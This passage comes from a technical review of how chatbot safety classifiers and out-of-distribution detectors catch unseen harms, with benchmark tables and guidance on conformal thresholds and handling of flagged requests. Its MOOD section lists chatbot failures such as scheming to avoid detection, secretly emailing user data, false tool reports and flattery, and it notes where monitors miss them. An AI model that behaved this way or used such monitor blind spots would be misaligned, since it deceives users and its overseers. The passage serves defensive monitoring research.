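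Calvi and colleagues used pairs of examples with the same text but different questions to teach the model to follow the question. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. The correct answer was "yes" to a question about the first category and "no" to a question about the second. A model that only detected harm in general would get the second question wrong.

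The test of Shieldstral used a separately designed list of 52 detailed categories, with examples written by different language models. Each question came with content that fitted it and content that violated a related category instead. For a question about deliberate physical harm, for instance, one text described an assault and the other a kidnapping. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters.

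These are strong results, but few of the harms were entirely new to Shieldstral. Ten of the 12 broad groups in the test list had a loose counterpart in its training list. The test list differed mainly in how it named and divided the categories.

An earlier stage of the model shows how much the training data contributed. Calvi and colleagues measured the following on a validation set with the same 52 categories:

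| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public datasets | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public datasets and generated pairs | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final mixture of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

With public data alone, the model missed more than half of the violations, even though each question described what to look for. About 62% of the answers in this set should be "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 77%. The F1 gain from the generated pairs is therefore smaller than it first appears in the table. Much of the final gain came from mixing in the other models, which restored precision.

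Roblox, the gaming platform, found that training data had a larger effect. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter guardrail on three public datasets and on synthetic conversations. Its F1 was 79.6% on their own benchmark, which covers 23 of the platform's rules, but only 20.3% when it was trained without the synthetic conversations. Flagging every example would have scored 47%, since 31% of them are violations.

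A language model used Roblox's own policy to write the prompts for the synthetic conversations, so the 79.6% does not measure performance on unseen categories. The 20.3% scored without synthetic data comes closer, because the public datasets contain little about rules such as those against directing users off the platform or discussing political figures. That score may understate the model's ability, however, because this version failed to produce valid answers on another benchmark, and some of its errors here may also be formatting problems. GPT-4o scored 66.3% with no special training on these rules, so a capable general model may follow an unfamiliar policy better than a small guardrail that has learned a different one.

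Tests on images give similar evidence. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested their guardrail of the same name on eight categories that were not on its training list: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Each model received a policy and four examples described in words. SafeVision did about as well as GPT-4o and a general model with 26 billion parameters, and much better than the specialised guardrails LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3.

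At least five of the eight categories were not really new, because SafeVision's training definitions already mention alcohol, drugs and guns under weapons and substance abuse, bullying under hate, and fires under disasters. Gambling and cults are the clearest examples of unseen harms. Xu and colleagues found that a smaller, two-billion-parameter version tended to keep using its original categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

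Part of SafeVision's training resembles ProGuard's. For some questions, Xu and colleagues removed the definition of the correct category and trained the model to refuse to answer. ProGuard's method gives an operator more information because it still marks the content as unsafe.

### When nobody has named the harm

A written policy can help only after someone has thought of the harm. Its main benefit is speed, since an operator who discovers a new harm can add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining the classifier.

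A model can help write the policy. While training SafeVision, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the images that the guardrail had misclassified and extend the policy when the images showed something it did not define. But they used labelled images to find those mistakes. On live traffic, someone would first have to notice that a harmful request had got through.

Another option is to ask a question that doesn't depend on a list of categories, such as "Is this message unsafe?" Shieldstral's training included questions like this, which give a general harm score. Asking one along with a question for each category is a promising way to flag and reject with one model, but the test on 52 categories did not include this combination.

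Waibl and colleagues provide some evidence that general models can flag harms without a list of categories. They tried three prompts on the 1,400 requests. In the short prompt, they asked only whether the request was harmful. The two longer prompts described the job of a moderation system, and one of them also included the benchmark's 11 categories.

| Accuracy | Short question | Longer prompt, no categories | Longer prompt with categories |
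|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Adding the categories to the longer prompt raised two models' scores by 2 to 4 points, made no difference to a third and lowered the fourth's by about 3 points. Three of the four models scored higher with the short question, which listed no categories, than with the prompt that listed them. So these models could recognise most of the harm without being told the categories.

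That result covers well-known harms, which very probably appeared in the models' general training data. The casino request may well involve one of these harms, since unlicensed gambling is illegal in many countries and widely written about. But a model could not learn from general knowledge that Roblox restricts political figures, or what rule a bank introduced last week, so an operator still has to write down its own rules.

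## Detectors that measure distance from the training data

Distance-based detectors measure how far a request lies from the training data, not whether it is harmful. The operator can then reject the most distant requests. This requires no harm categories or written policy, but it catches new harms only if harmful requests lie farther from the training data than harmless ones.

### How the three main scores work

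The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the training data, taking into account how the training data is spread out:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the input's list of features and μ is the average list in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For two features a and b that each have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

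D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose a measures talk of money and b measures talk of work. In harmless training requests, their correlation r is 0.8, because people who mention money are usually discussing their jobs. A question about a pay rise lies at (2, 2), and the casino request lies at (2, −2). Both are at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second is larger because training requests rarely combine so much talk of money with so little talk of work. A threshold of 4 would accept the pay rise question and reject the casino request. The threshold accepts only points inside an ellipse, so it avoids the half-space problem.

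*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this distance to neural classifiers, using one average per class and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. An input's score is its distance to the nearest class average. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improved detection by first scaling every input's feature vector to the same length. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), that version has no settings to tune.

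A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example, such as the fifth. This helps when the training data forms separate groups. Suppose half the harmless requests are about cooking and lie near −3 on some feature, and the other half are about programming and lie near 3. A Mahalanobis distance that uses a single average is smallest at 0, where there are no requests. The nearest-neighbour score would be about 3 there and almost 0 inside either group.

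Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The developer usually trains the model on familiar text first. If it gives the T tokens (words or parts of words) of a message the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T)

A message in which every token has a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. If 5 of its 100 tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 5.3. A few very strange words can therefore go unnoticed in a long message.

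### Changes in meaning and changes in style

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways text can differ from the training data. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes only features unrelated to the label. For example, book reviews use much the same words of praise as film reviews, but with "book" in place of "movie". *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) uses the same distinction.

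The distinction between semantic shift and background shift is close to the one between requests that are new in content and requests that are new in form, but the two don't match when a new topic is harmless. A question about restoring a harpsichord may be new in content, but for a safe/unsafe classifier it is a background shift, because the topic doesn't affect the label. The casino request is a semantic shift. A distance detector may detect only that both topics are new.

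Arora and colleagues compared the top softmax probability of a classifier with the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the same familiar texts. These are some of their AUROC results:

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | semantic | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia entries in 4 classes | Entries in other classes | semantic | 0.89 | 0.75 |
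| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | background | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | background | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Softmax probabilities detected both semantic shifts better than perplexity did, but perplexity did better on 11 of 12 background shifts. A classifier's probabilities depend mainly on features that predict the label, so a change of genre has little effect on them, whereas every word affects perplexity.

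Perplexity detects background shifts well, but detecting them is not always useful. The classifier trained on short film reviews still classified 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, so there was little reason to reject them. For moderation, the results suggest that perplexity is better at detecting requests in classical Chinese than a plainly worded casino request. But only two of the comparisons tested new classes, and the models were small and several years old.

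### Adding distance detectors to a guard model

Existing guard models have already trained on most known harms, which makes it hard to find a fair test of new ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a restricted training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure, which they used for testing:

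- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request, for example with a cipher, and the chatbot answers it
- false claims about tools, such as announcing that a playlist is ready after the attempt to create it returned an error
- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone else
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the chatbot's written reasoning reveals a malicious aim and a plan to avoid detection
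- extreme flattery
- controlling replies, which steer the user towards harmful choices

Only jailbreaks are misuse by the user. The other six are misbehaviour by the chatbot, often in response to a harmless request, so most of MOOD provides only indirect evidence about new harms like the casino request.

Feng and colleagues checked the separation by having a language model search samples of the training data for each held-out failure. The model flagged 7.8% of conversations for controlling replies and 0.3% to 2.9% for each of the other failures. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

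They combined the scores as follows:

combined score = guard model's score + λ × distance score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not use the held-out failures for tuning. They then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall, in %, of a guard model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

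| Held-out failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
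| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The paper reports that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages also include familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model alone caught 90.8%. On the seven held-out failures, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. It improved most on jailbreaks, which are mostly new in form. No method caught more than 2% of the insecure code.

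The gain also depended on the model. With both detectors, the paper's average rose from 36.0% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, but only from 40.4% to 40.8% for Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 2 9B, the gain shrank to about 2 points when the threshold allowed only 0.5% false positives.

The two detectors helped with different failures. Flattery raises perplexity because it fills a reply with unusual praise. A false claim about a tool involves only a few odd words, which have little effect on the average across the reply. To explain the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the Mahalanobis detector gave the largest relative gains on failures far from that line. These relative gains can be misleading. Insecure code was one of those failures, and that model's recall on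 it rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced the 98.4% rate to 7.6% without changing average recall.

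Twenty examples are easy to collect, but someone first has to notice the problem, and 7.6% is still far above 1%. Adding examples could also hide a new harm. For instance, messages from people trying to stop gambling would bring the training data closer to the casino request.

### Training on more kinds of failure instead

More varied training data might make distance detectors unnecessary. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard model on the original data and six of the seven failures, then measuring its recall on the seventh. They repeated this for each failure.

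For Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the failure left out was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% with two distance detectors. Recall was higher than with the detectors on scheming (81.6% compared with 37.1%) and hidden tool use (40.7% compared with 2.8%), but lower on jailbreaks (61.2% compared with 70.0%). Neither approach helped much with insecure code.

Part of the gain comes from training on failures similar to the one being tested. Adding only hidden tool use to the training data raised recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate this effect from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues trained six separate guard models, each on one additional failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. A single model trained on all six failures did much better than this combination on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or slightly worse on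 most of the others. They concluded that variety helps with only some failures.

That comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six models wrongly flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. A developer who has varied harmful examples should therefore train on them first. Adding a distance detector afterwards may still help with disguised requests.

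### Learning only from safe prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly instructions to chatbots, and no harmful examples. Three general-purpose embedding models turn each prompt into lists of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together.

T3 draws a ball around each safe training prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. It also draws a ball around each incoming prompt, reaching the k-th nearest neighbour among the other incoming prompts in the same batch. For each embedding model, it then computes four features of an incoming prompt:

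1. whether the prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball
2. how many safe prompts' balls contain it
3. what share of the safe prompts lie inside its own ball
4. whether its own ball contains any safe prompt at all

This gives 12 numbers per prompt. A statistical model fitted to these numbers for safe prompts then measures how unusual a new prompt's numbers are. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models: a mixture of bell curves and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data.

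The last two features depend on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose the safe training prompts lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and k is 1. An ordinary prompt at 2.5 is inside two safe balls, and a casino request at 8 is inside none, so the first two features separate them. If the batch contains another casino request at 8.1, the ball around 8 has a radius of only 0.1 and contains no safe prompts. But if the rest of the batch is ordinary prompts at 1.5 and 2.5, the ball around 8 extends to 2.5 and contains the safe prompts at 3 and 4. The ball around 2.5 also contains two safe prompts, so the last two features are the same for the prompts at 2.5 and 8.

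Benchmark tests contain many harmful prompts from one source, but a new harm may be rare in live traffic. In an ablation on four datasets, T3 had an FPR95 of 0.1% to 1.6% with all four features, but 21% to 35% with only the first two. T3 may therefore perform closer to the second range on an isolated casino request.

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their reported figures seem to give the share of harmful prompts that pass when the threshold lets 95% of safe prompts pass. One of their results, 22.17%, matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts in that test and no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

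The following results are for the version with the one-class support vector machine.

| Harmful dataset | Kind of text | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | social-media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | social-media posts | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| HatEval | social-media posts | 0.990 | 4.1% |
| CivilComments | online comments | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | requests | 0.862 | 45.4% |
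| HarmBench | requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | requests | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | requests | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | requests | 0.580 | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues compare T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model they call the best baseline. Their results also include a stronger baseline, Google's Perspective API, at 51.7%. T3 is still far ahead on OffensEval, but Perspective did slightly better than T3 on CivilComments, with 14.1%.

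### Whether T3 detects harm or genre

T3's safe examples are mostly instructions, while several of the harmful datasets are social-media posts. A detector that flagged every social-media post would score almost perfectly on OffensEval. Testing on harmless posts would reveal this mistake, but the safe examples in these tests all came from the same collection of prompts that T3 was trained on.

The results for requests suggest that genre explains much of T3's success. Its average AUROC was 0.98 on the six datasets of toxic posts, comments and other text, but 0.76 on the six datasets of requests, which look more like its safe examples. On BeaverTails, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest, OpenAI's moderation service had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.88 and 0.83, higher than either version of T3. AdvBench is an exception, possibly because many of its requests resemble each other, which would raise T3's AUROC through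 the batch-dependent features.

Simpler distance scores did even worse on requests. Ganguly and colleagues also applied Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance directly to the embeddings.

| AUROC | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.45 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the harmful requests usually looked more typical than the safe ones. A likely reason is that many harmful requests are short, plain questions, while a broad collection of safe instructions includes long and unusual ones. The detector could easily miss the casino request for the same reason.

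On one set of toxic prompts, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages, but Ganguly and colleagues did not match the harmful prompts in each language with harmless ones in the same language. Given the Swahili result in MOOD, it is hard to know here, too, how much of this success comes from detecting harm.

OR-Bench provides the best evidence that T3 can detect more than genre, because it compares harmful requests with harmless ones that sound risky, and both are chatbot requests on sensitive topics. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. The version with a mixture of bell curves had a lower AUROC, 0.911, but missed slightly fewer harmful requests, 22.2% compared with 25.2%. Llama Guard 3 missed only 14.8%.

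For this test, however, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless requests. T3 still learned from safe data alone, but this approach requires safe examples that closely match the harmful ones. To cover gambling, a developer would have to know that the topic mattered and collect harmless requests about casinos and betting. The harmful requests also made up more than a quarter of the test set, which probably helped the batch-dependent features.

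T3 also did well on HILL, a set of 46 harmful requests reworded as students' questions. After training on 1,250 ordinary instructions, it missed two of the requests. One method produced all 46, so they may share a recognisable style. Ganguly and colleagues also tested HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations, using the preferred replies as safe examples and the rejected ones as harmful examples. Every method performed at about chance level. The preferred replies included profanity and other toxic text, so the detectors learned to accept such text as typical.

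Performance also depends on which model produces the embeddings. Ganguly and colleagues chose general-purpose models because they believe that fine-tuning for a task makes unfamiliar text harder to separate. But in MOOD, the Mahalanobis detector's average recall was 44.8% with the fine-tuned guard model's activations and 39.4% with those of the original language model. A developer should probably try both kinds of model.

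### When learning from safe data can work

The activations of a language model contain thousands of numbers, and outlier detectors often do poorly with so many dimensions. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that detection is still feasible because similar inputs differ in only a few ways. Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

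1. Give the request to a language model and record the activations at the last token of its reply.
2. Convert them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero. In some of the models, 4,096 numbers become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a typical input.
3. Group the safe training examples into clusters with similar features.
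4. Keep only the features that are most often active in the safe data.
5. For a new input, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the input's kept features and the cluster's average.

A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep for each cluster and slightly adjusts the autoencoder for that cluster. Its score is the error in reconstructing the original activations.

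Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. Their safe data included the safe parts of the test benchmarks, so genre should have been less of a giveaway than in most of T3's tests. These are the results for five language models with at least eight billion parameters:

| Method | Average AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
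|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 41–64% |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.903 | 38–73% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 26–68% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 45–72% |
| Linear classifier trained on harmful examples | 0.986 | 90–96% |

Learning from safe data clearly worked to some extent, but the new methods were only slightly better than Mahalanobis distance. On a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, no detector trained only on safe data reached an AUROC of 0.80. The linear classifier did much better, but its training data included the kinds of harm in the test, so its result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unseen kinds.

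The evidence that the useful features are local is mixed. In three of the models, about 20 directions explained 90% of the variation within a typical cluster. Keeping only the most common features also raised AUROC by 0.12 on one model and 0.09 on another, though by 0.01 or less on the other three. But even though Chen and colleagues' argument is about differences between clusters, their average AUROC fell from 0.904 with one shared list of features to 0.790 when they chose the most common features separately for each cluster.

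They also proved a bound on how many safe examples FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the detector fitted to n examples with the one that unlimited safe data would produce, using the same threshold for both. With probability at least 1 − δ, if n is large enough, the share of safe inputs on which they disagree is at most:

η + L × [ρ + √(2s ÷ (nπ)) × (v + B√(2 log(4K ÷ δ)))]

Here s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster, K is the number of clusters, and π is the share of safe data in the smallest cluster. The constants v and B limit the spread within clusters, and L limits how many safe inputs lie near the threshold. The quantities η and ρ account for errors in fitting the clusters.

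The part of the bound that comes from limited data depends on s ÷ n. If 200 features vary instead of all 16,384, the detector needs about 80 times fewer examples to keep this part at the same value, other things being equal. The total number of features affects only how many examples the method needs to choose the right features, and this requirement grows with the logarithm of the total. The theorem takes the autoencoder as given and doesn't show that η and ρ are small. It also covers only safe inputs, and as Chen and colleagues point out, whether harmful inputs lie far from safe ones depends on the harmful data too.

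FreqMask-KM initially did poorly in a practical test of that condition. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from training, its AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, so the detector usually rated harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones.

They then adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. This works because harmful and new harmless data tend to fall into different clusters. FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, but the adjusted detector no longer learns from safe data alone. The harmful examples came from the same datasets as the test, so the higher figures apply to harms that someone has already found and labelled.

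## Setting thresholds on live traffic and handling flagged requests

A distance detector or a general harm score gives each request a number, and the operator has to choose the threshold above which the system rejects a request. Examples of the new harm would help with this choice, but an operator who had them could train on them instead. So operators usually have to set the threshold using only harmless requests.

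### Thresholds from harmless requests

The simplest method uses a quantile of the scores:

1. Collect a calibration sample of harmless requests that the detector did not train on.
2. Score each of them.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds.

In a sample of 10,000 requests, 100 lie above this threshold. This method needs no harmful examples, whereas DOC fits its thresholds to examples of each known class. This method controls only the false positive rate, so it does not guarantee any level of recall on a new harm.

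A conformal p-value makes the same idea exact for small samples. For a calibration sample of n requests, where a higher score means a more suspicious request:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new request's score) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose n is 1,999 and 9 calibration requests score at least as high as the casino request. Its p-value is 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.005. A system that rejects every request with a p-value of 0.01 or less would reject it.

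This rule wrongly rejects at most 1% of harmless requests. A new harmless request and the calibration sample together have 2,000 scores. If the requests are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new request's score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 20 in 2,000 chance of being among the 20 highest. Ties can only make rejection rarer. Random draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, but a sample from last year and a request from today may not be.

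A p-value of 0.005 means that about 1 in 200 harmless requests would look at least this suspicious. It is not the probability that the request is harmless. Small calibration samples limit how low the p-value can go. With 50 calibration requests, the minimum is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02, so a 1% rule would never reject anything.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 1% limit holds only on average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. With one particular sample of 1,600 requests, the true rate could be higher, and their formula gives about a 3% chance that the rate exceeds 1.5%. The typical relative error is about 1 ÷ √(n × target rate), where n is the number of requests in the sample. At a 1% target, this error is 25% for 1,600 requests and 10% for 10,000. A 0.1% target needs 100,000 requests to reach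 the same 10% error.

Bates and colleagues also give a correction that raises the p-values so that the limit on the false positive rate holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration requests, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. This makes the false positive rate more reliable but reduces recall somewhat.

### Detectors that give only a few different scores

A threshold can't separate requests that have the same score. This is a problem for operators who ask a language model to state how likely a request is to be harmful, because the answers tend to be round numbers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConformalGuard* on phishing and spam emails, with a target false positive rate of 1%. They compared thresholds from an ordinary validation set with conformal thresholds from 2,000 legitimate emails.

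| Scorer | Different scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives / recall | Conformal threshold: false positives / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target every time, but for GPT-4o the only available step down was so large that recall fell by 32 points. Averaging three randomly varied answers from GPT-4o produced 105 different scores, 73.2% recall and 0.5% false positives. Both language models are old, but a newer model that answers in round numbers would have the same problem. Operators with access to the logits can get a finer score from a single run.

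### How the sample moves the threshold

Two samples of ordinary chatbot traffic can give quite different thresholds. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven safety monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a service with a million requests a day, that would mean 20,000 to 36,000 false flags instead of 10,000.

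When Karne set the thresholds on LMSYS instead, the monitors flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat and missed more of the harmful requests. The table shows how many they missed out of 344 harmful requests that the chatbot refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

| Monitor | WildChat, 0.1% false positives | WildChat, 1% | WildChat, 10% | LMSYS, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 39 | 258 |
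| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 85 | 330 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 107 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 272 | 330 |

These figures show that the choice of harmless sample used to set the threshold can matter as much as the choice of monitor. WildGuard missed fewer requests than Qwen3Guard when both thresholds were set on the same sample, but slightly more when its threshold was set on LMSYS and Qwen3Guard's on WildChat. The requests involve familiar kinds of harm, so the figures don't measure recall on unseen categories.

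Karne filtered both collections the same way, but they still differed. About 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. In addition, 28% of the LMSYS prompts had markers in place of personal information. Neither collection is the right sample for another service, so an operator should calibrate on its own recent traffic and check the false positive rate separately for each large customer or language group.

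Bista and colleagues had a similar result with email. After calibration on one collection of legitimate messages to a target false positive rate of 1%, BERT flagged 2.1% of another. They also give an upper limit on the false positive rate, which is the target plus ε if harmless traffic changes by a total variation distance of ε. For example, if a sports tournament starts and 2% of harmless requests are now about betting odds, the detector could at worst flag all of them, raising the false positive rate from 1% to about 3%. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

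### Harmful requests hidden in the sample

A sample of live traffic may contain unnoticed harmful requests. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that these usually make the threshold too strict. Suppose the threshold is set to flag 1% of 10,000 sampled requests, and 50 of the 10,000 are harmful and score very high. Then only 50 of the 100 flagged requests are benign, so the true false positive rate is about 0.5%, and the detector catches fewer harmful requests than it could at the intended 1%.

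Deleting the highest scores without checking them causes the opposite error. If the operator removes the top 100 of 10,000 requests and all 100 were harmless, the new threshold flags another 99 of the remaining 9,900, so the actual false positive rate is about 2%. Bashari and colleagues suggest having people label a small batch of the highest-scoring requests, such as 50, and removing only the harmful ones.

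Contamination of the threshold-setting sample hardly matters for a rare new harm, because a sample of 10,000 requests might contain one case. Known harms that the operator forgot to remove are a bigger concern. Contamination can push the false positive rate below its target only if the detector scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones. Some of the simple distance scores that Ganguly and colleagues tested gave harmful requests lower scores, and contamination could then raise the false positive rate above its target.

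### When misuse is rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are unseen misuse and the rest are harmless. Its detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45%, close to what existing classifiers achieved on gambling, copyright and the categories missing from OpenAI's list. Each day it produces:

- 999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false flags
- 100 × 45% = 45 true flags

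Only about one in 223 flagged requests is harmful, and another 55 harmful requests are not flagged. Reading every flagged request would take 167 hours a day at one minute each.

A stricter threshold reduces the work but lowers recall. The next table gives a rough guide to this tradeoff by applying WildGuard's results on Karne's softly worded requests to the same traffic.

| False positive rate | Recall | False flags per day | True flags per day | Harmful share of flags |
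|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 1,000 | 13 | about 1 in 80 |
| 1% | 49% | 9,999 | 49 | about 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 89% | 99,990 | 89 | about 1 in 1,100 |

An operator may prefer to limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard method for this, and Bates and colleagues prove that it works with conformal p-values. To keep the average share of false flags at or below q, the procedure sorts the p-values of m requests from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q ÷ m, and flags the k requests with the lowest p-values.

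With a million requests and q = 0.5, flagging 90 requests requires the 90th smallest p-value to be at most 0.000045. A p-value that low requires more than 22,000 calibration requests. About 45 harmless requests would have p-values this low by chance, so the other 45 flagged requests would have to be harmful. The detector would therefore need to keep its 45% recall at a false positive rate of 0.0045% instead of 1%. None of the detectors discussed so far has come close to that on unseen harms, so the procedure would usually flag few requests or none.

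### What can follow a rejection

Most rejected requests are harmless, so what the system does next matters as much as the threshold. The main options have different drawbacks for the 9,999 harmless requests and the 45 harmful ones.

| Action | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Block | the user gets no help | the user gets no help |
| Answer with limits | the answer is less useful | the user gets only general information |
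| Send to a stronger model | a short delay and some computing cost | the system blocks them if the stronger model recognises the harm |
| Queue for human review | reviewers' time, and a long wait if the system holds the reply | reviewers can learn about the new harm, but perhaps only after the chatbot has answered |

Blocking every flagged request makes sense only if answering a harmful request does more than about 222 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one (9,999 ÷ 45). That might be true for instructions for a dangerous weapon, but it is unlikely to be true for plagiarism. Operators can't tell from an unfamiliarity score which kind of request they are dealing with, which is a strong argument against blocking on that score alone.

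Answering with limits reduces the harm from both wrongly refusing a request and wrongly fulfilling it. For the casino request, the chatbot could explain that online gambling generally requires a licence and how to apply for one, which would still be useful to someone with a legitimate business, without helping to run an unlicensed site or find people to bet there. This works less well when any correct answer is harmful, or when a partial answer is useless, as with a request to debug a program.

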